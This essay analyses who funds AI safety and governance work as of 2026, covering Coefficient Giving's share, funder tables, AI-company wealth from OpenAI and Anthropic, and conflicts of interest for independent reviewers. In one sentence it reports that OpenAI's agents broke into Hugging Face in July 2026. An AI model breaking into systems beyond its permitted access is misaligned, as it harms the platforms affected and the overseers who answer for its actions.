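Cotra explained in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's staff used quantitative estimates far less for longtermist grants than for global health. They had too few projects to compare, and spent most of their effort finding anyone who wanted to do the work. In his account of the early governance grants, Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation was still deciding what threshold to use for longtermist giving. Its traditional threshold for other grants was at least 100 times as much good as a basic benchmark.

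Berger's March 2026 letter still refers to a cost-effectiveness bar, but gives no figure for AI. He credits Coefficient's global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives and its farm animal grants with improving the lives of over 3 billion animals, but for AI safety he points to the researchers and organisations it supported and what they went on to do. None of the criteria in Coefficient's 2026 governance call required an estimate of the risk removed.

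The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators use numbers to compare applicants, but these numbers need not represent an amount of risk. According to Sempere, the Long-Term Future Fund spends around an hour on each grant, which leaves little time for modelling. Founders Pledge uses explicit cost estimates for climate work and relied partly on interviews to evaluate Horizon.

Sempere recommends estimating intermediate results, such as research insights or contact with officials, and checking whether a project is obviously much better or worse than the alternatives. He would use expert intuition in moderation and avoid scoring grants with a checklist, because an organisation with twice the score may not do twice as much good. By 2026 he no longer thought work like his thresholds was worth the effort, given how idiosyncratic funders are.

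Intermediate results are poor measures of risk, but grantmakers can use them to test some of their guesses. Suppose a grantmaker gives each of 20 policy grants a 30% chance that a government will adopt one of its main recommendations within two years. If she is right, about six should succeed. If at most one does, she should lower her estimates of how often research changes decisions, because so few successes would occur less than 1% of the time if the 30% figure were correct. She would also need to estimate how many recommendations governments would have adopted anyway, and she could not learn from the number of successes how much each one reduced the risk.

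## Where the money comes from and what depending on it does

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have provided most of the money that Coefficient Giving has given away, and in 2025 Coefficient gave more to AI safety than all the other main funders combined. It may not stay dominant, because Anthropic's stock-market listing and OpenAI's restructuring have created charitable fortunes far bigger than Tuna and Moskovitz's. Many of the new donors own shares in the companies that AI governance is supposed to restrain.

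### The main funders

The figures below come from Manifund's funder bulletin of summer 2026. They cover technical and policy work on AI safety together, because the bulletin has no separate total for governance. Many are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis of the 2026 figure |
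|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | An estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | Twice the amount for January to June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 | Midpoint of the fund's plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 | The funder's plans |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 | A guess |
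| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 | Twice the amount for the first half |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 | A guess at AI safety's share of a $1 billion plan |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 | An estimate |

Coefficient gave 74% of the $541 million these funders gave in 2025. Including a few smaller funds would lower its share to about 72%.

The $400 million figure may be too low, because it covers only the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving has made public. In its March letter, Berger wrote that the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. If the bulletin had counted all of those, the remaining two dozen or so grants would have to average about $10 million each. It seems more likely that the public list is missing some of the technical grants.

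The $1 billion estimate for Coefficient's AI giving in 2026 looks too high. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By September Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, according to Smith's interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). In July it had raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. If both figures are right, AI safety could get $1 billion only if biosecurity, animal welfare and all its other causes got nothing. These figures leave some room for error, because Coefficient may pay GiveWell's money out over a longer period, and Berger said spending so far was already more than twice the amount for 2025. If Coefficient's AI giving stayed at $400 million and the other estimates were right, its share of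 the 2026 total would be 34%, compared with 56% if it gave $1 billion.

Grantees can't easily replace Coefficient's funding. Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all support GovAI, provided more than 90% of the money in the table for 2025. A centre that lost Coefficient's support would have to persuade much smaller funders to make up the difference.

The bulletin's estimates also imply that some funders will have very little time for each decision. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away $250 million for AI safety, or $125 million each. Even if Coefficient gave $1 billion, it would have about $14 million per person to give away.

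### Fortunes made in AI

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing. Nearly all of this came from the company's restructuring that October, which gave the foundation about 26% of OpenAI and rights to more shares. The foundation gave away $41 million in 2025.

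The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking has since sped up. A Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), puts the foundation's grant commitments over the past eight months at $1 billion, of which it has paid several hundred million. These commitments cover all its causes, including disease research and AI's effect on jobs.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches their donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

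The table compares the value of these promises with the sums committed in dollars. The figures for the fund, the employees and the company's match come from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting.

| Source | Value | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's holding | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $1 billion in approved grants |
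| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share | No total announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | $200 million to study AI's effect on workers |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $23 billion | No total announced |
| Anthropic's match for employees | About $53 billion | 550 million shares reserved |

The five values add up to $435 billion, though the founders' pledges may overlap with those of other employees. The dollar commitments come to $1.2 billion, less than half a percent of the total. Nearly everything else depends on share prices and on people keeping their promises. If both companies lost half their value, the total would fall by more than $200 billion.

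Even a small change in the share price involves a large sum by this field's standards. The Public Benefit Fund holds nearly 850 million shares, so its stake gained about $10 billion in value when the price rose from $83 to $95. The gain was almost 19 times what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

### Will it be $40 billion a year?

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on a May essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year gives $37 billion. Berger compared the added giving to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

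The 10% annual spending rate is the doubtful part of this estimate. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is only 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025. To spend 10%, it would have to give away nearly $17 billion a year, and the value of its stake has probably risen since. If all the new donors gave at the foundation's current rate, their $370 billion would provide about $2.2 billion a year.

OpenAI has also postponed one of the two listings, its own, and instead raised private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI data centres. The foundation can still make grants without a listing, but large blocks of private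 shares are harder to sell.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then use donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction immediately and wait, perhaps for years, to recommend grants. A donor who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come in 2027 therefore can't count on much of this money arriving in time.

A small part of $40 billion would be enough to transform AI governance. If 2% went to AI safety, it would provide $800 million a year, well above the $541 million of 2025. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if much more money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives probably does more good than one given afterwards, because early donors can still fund things that would otherwise have to wait.

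The public also pays for part of these gifts. Someone who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing owes about $240,000 in federal tax on the gain. If they donate the shares instead, nobody pays that tax, and they can deduct the shares' full market value from their other income. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* calls this a double benefit and reports that some members of Congress are worried about the lost revenue. That loss gives taxpayers a reasonable claim to know where the money goes. In July 2026 Berger discussed what this money means for democracy with the political theorist Rob Reich at *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an event held by the magazine Asterisk.

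### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other group to analyse the breach.

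Berger says this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He is probably right about the past, but Stan worries about who will fund the next organization like Redwood.

So far, Coefficient's main donors have depended very little on AI companies. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that Moskovitz had about $11 billion and that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, held about $10 billion more. Their stake in Anthropic was worth around $500 million, about 2% of the total. Anthropic's value then rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. If nobody has sold the stake, it is probably now worth well over $1 billion, which would still be a small part of their wealth.

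Tuna said that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large profit would go to philanthropy, and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The couple therefore no longer get richer when Anthropic does well, but a higher share price still gives their philanthropy more money to give away. They also haven't disclosed which non-profit received the shares, so outsiders can't check who decides when to sell. Selling the stake and reporting the sale would resolve both problems.

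Personal ties are harder to remove. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He led the rewriting of the company's safety framework, and Anthropic published the new version in February 2026. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the framework recommends reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do those reviews.

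A rule about financial interests may not be enough, because a reviewer can feel financial pressure without owning any shares in the company it reviews. In an invented example, a non-profit reviewer spends $10 million a year, $6 million of it from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed percentage of their wealth. The reviewer finds a serious fault in a new model, and Anthropic's share price falls by 10%. If the donors' wealth is all in Anthropic shares, the reviewer loses $600,000. If they also decide that the reviewer was unfair and stop giving, it loses all $6 million.

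The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and it lists independent testing and stronger industry standards among the things it wants to fund. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded the company, runs the programme. A strict test that delayed OpenAI's next model could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation could still fund good tests of biological risks or of rival companies' models, but a group that tests OpenAI's models would be more credible if someone else funded it.

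### What organisations do about it

METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses corporate money from frontier AI companies and, for now, personal donations from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from those companies' employees.

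Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, as the article discloses. The article's criticism of Coefficient is therefore some evidence that grantees can speak freely, although a reporter can't easily tell what colleagues chose not to write.

Rules about direct donations don't cover money given through pooled funds. An Anthropic engineer who can't give to a reviewer could give to a fund, whose staff could then make a grant to the reviewer. The reviewer would depend less on the engineer, who wouldn't choose the recipient and couldn't punish it for one report. But if most of a fund's donors worked at Anthropic, the fund's staff might still hesitate to upset them. Grantees that refuse AI money would need to ask funds where their money comes from, and funds would need to be willing to answer.

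Long grants help too, because a reviewer that already has five years of money can survive an angry donor in a way that one renewing every year can't. Redwood shows how uneven income can be. The newsletter post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's contributions almost disappeared in one year's tax filing, but couldn't establish whether this reflected a funder's decision or just the end of a grant. The drop may partly reflect accounting, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once.

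One argument for letting safety funders keep some AI shares is that the shares should rise if AI advances faster than expected, which is when the work becomes more urgent. If AI stalls, the funder will have less money but also less to do. This works as long as share prices rise and fall with the danger. After a serious accident, prices would probably fall as the danger grew, so budgets would shrink when investigators were most needed.

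The field has already suffered from depending on one fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants to many organisations linked to effective altruism, and when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some faced demands to return money they had received. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and selling that stake for $884 million helped repay FTX's customers. Kaufman argues that a crash in Anthropic's shares would be less damaging, because nobody could reclaim donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. But grantees might still have hired people, counting on promised donations that donors could no longer make.

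### What one outlook leaves out

A field can become narrower if one funder provides most of its money, even when that money has no link to AI companies. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a version of this criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, which sustains itself through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

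Open Philanthropy's early grants fit this description quite well, since they paid for career advice at 80,000 Hours as well as for research. The same donor could fund the forecast someone read, the career advice they took and the job they ended up in. At each step, that person would meet others who had followed the same path.

This explains how beliefs about AI risk spread, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Newcomers to every field learn its assumptions. Most sciences can correct theirs with experiments, but nobody can run an experiment on extinction. Events have still corrected some beliefs, including Berger's about AI progress. Some of his colleagues made better forecasts than he did, which is a good reason to take their views of AI's abilities seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

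Critics also say that funders neglect existing harms, such as biased hiring systems and job losses. Coefficient's AI programme does put catastrophes first, but its donors intended this. This focus becomes a problem for the wider debate if researchers who study present harms can't find other funders, or if officials hear mainly from people with one set of priorities.

The new AI fortunes may partly correct this by funding work on present harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, and the first commitment from Anthropic's fund is for research on workers. But neither is likely to lead to a demand that the companies stop building more powerful models.

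Groups that want AI development paused have the clearest complaint about funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to get little from Anthropic's employees. It also notes Karnofsky's argument for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down, which critics see as motivated reasoning.

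Coefficient's decision is weak evidence for Elmore's explanation, because a funder that sincerely believed a pause would fail, or would help less careful countries, would also have turned her down. Tallinn, who also invested early in Anthropic, supports strict limits on AI, so owning part of a company doesn't determine what a donor funds. A better test would be how Coefficient treats other proposals that would cost Anthropic money, such as strict liability or mandatory audits.

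### Would more funders help?

Coefficient agrees that it provides too large a share of the field's funding. In October 2025 it published a post asking other donors to enter the field and "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

An example with invented numbers shows the advantage of having several funders. If the only funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, those projects never happen. If three funders each make that mistake 30% of the time, independently, all three will reject a good project only 2.7% of the time.

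But having more funders also means more chances to fund something harmful. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. With one funder, the project goes ahead 10% of the time, and with three, at least one approves it 27% of the time. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. A new fellowship probably can't do much harm, so it benefits from a wide choice of funders. Before backing a campaign whose success could worsen a race between countries, funders should at least find out why others turned it down.

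Both calculations assume that funders judge independently, but they often don't. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons. If three funders ask the same few experts, all three may reject a proposal because of the same opinion.

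Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and at a public discussion in July he said he didn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role in the coming wave of giving. Whether he is right depends largely on the new donors. Many of them are busy, and Coefficient has the staff to advise them. If most of Anthropic's employees leave their giving to Coefficient, a single group of grantmakers will still decide where the money goes, even though it comes from more donors.

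### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups, more than a year before he criticised Amodei's pacing plan. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI safety movement, has traced the movement's funding and puts the total at about $2.9 billion. They describe the seemingly broad movement of worried experts as largely a campaign paid for by a few rich people.

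The total is more than five times what the main funders gave to all AI safety work in 2025, so it can't be one year's spending on policy. Anyone measuring spending on a political campaign would have to subtract technical research, which got at least $157 million from Coefficient in 2025 alone, along with training and any work on other risks, and avoid counting a grant twice when it passes through two funders. The remainder would still combine policy research and advocacy, which even the people who do them find difficult to separate.

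Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few donors pay for much of the field, that the same people move between funders, research centres and companies, and that this has helped bring the field's concerns to governments, as with the congressional fellows and RAND's work on the 2023 order. The claim that these groups are coordinated goes further, and disagreement among Coefficient's grantees about whether and how to restrict AI development counts against it, because a campaign with one message would not normally fund its own opponents. Sharing a funder may still make grantees less willing to criticise that funder or to question the importance of AI risk in general.

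Coefficient also publishes most of its grants, so critics can add them up. This is a fair but incomplete reply to the charge of secrecy, because some grants stay private and nobody outside Coefficient knows their total.

Defenders often add that the industry spends far more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than 200 times what the main funders gave to AI safety in all of 2025, but most of OpenAI's money pays for computers and engineers, and little of it for influencing laws. Lobbying budgets are a closer comparison. Meta and Google together spent more on lobbying in 2025, across all subjects, than Horizon received in three years. So the industry probably has the advantage in Washington, but by much less than total investment suggests.

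The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and Anthropic employees had given just over $400,000 to four such candidates by early 2026. The company has a stake in the result, so the public should judge this political spending as it would Meta's or Google's. The spending lends some support to Sacks's charge against Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the foundations and research centres are acting on the company's behalf.

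### Funders with other reasons

Several foundations that are not longtermist also fund AI governance. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which has long funded work on cybersecurity policy, has supported CSET alongside Open Philanthropy. Funders can want officials to understand computer chips whether they care about national security or the far future.

Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, mostly supports academic research, including work to make AI more capable, but it also backs some of the same safety organisations. The supporters listed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped pay for. FAR.AI does technical research on problems such as deception, and funders with very different aims have reason to want more reliable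 AI systems.

Other foundations fund different work. In October 2025 a group including the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education, culture and jobs. At $100 million a year, it would exceed Longview's AI safety giving in 2025. Much of the money will go to subjects that Coefficient's AI programme largely leaves to others, which partly addresses the complaint about present harms. It will do less for organisations that study how countries could verify an AI treaty.

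Overlap is greatest for work that is useful whatever one thinks about extinction, such as testing models, training officials and protecting AI systems from theft. Research that makes sense mainly if superintelligence is near, such as work on how to enforce a worldwide halt, still depends on a handful of donors who believe it is.

Funders outside longtermism can also have ties to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar chaired the Hewlett Foundation's board when he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Anthropic, helps choose its directors and advises its leaders. His experience as a judge and as head of the Carnegie Endowment makes him a good choice for the trust, but his two roles meant that a research centre could not avoid every connection with Anthropic by turning to Hewlett for funding.
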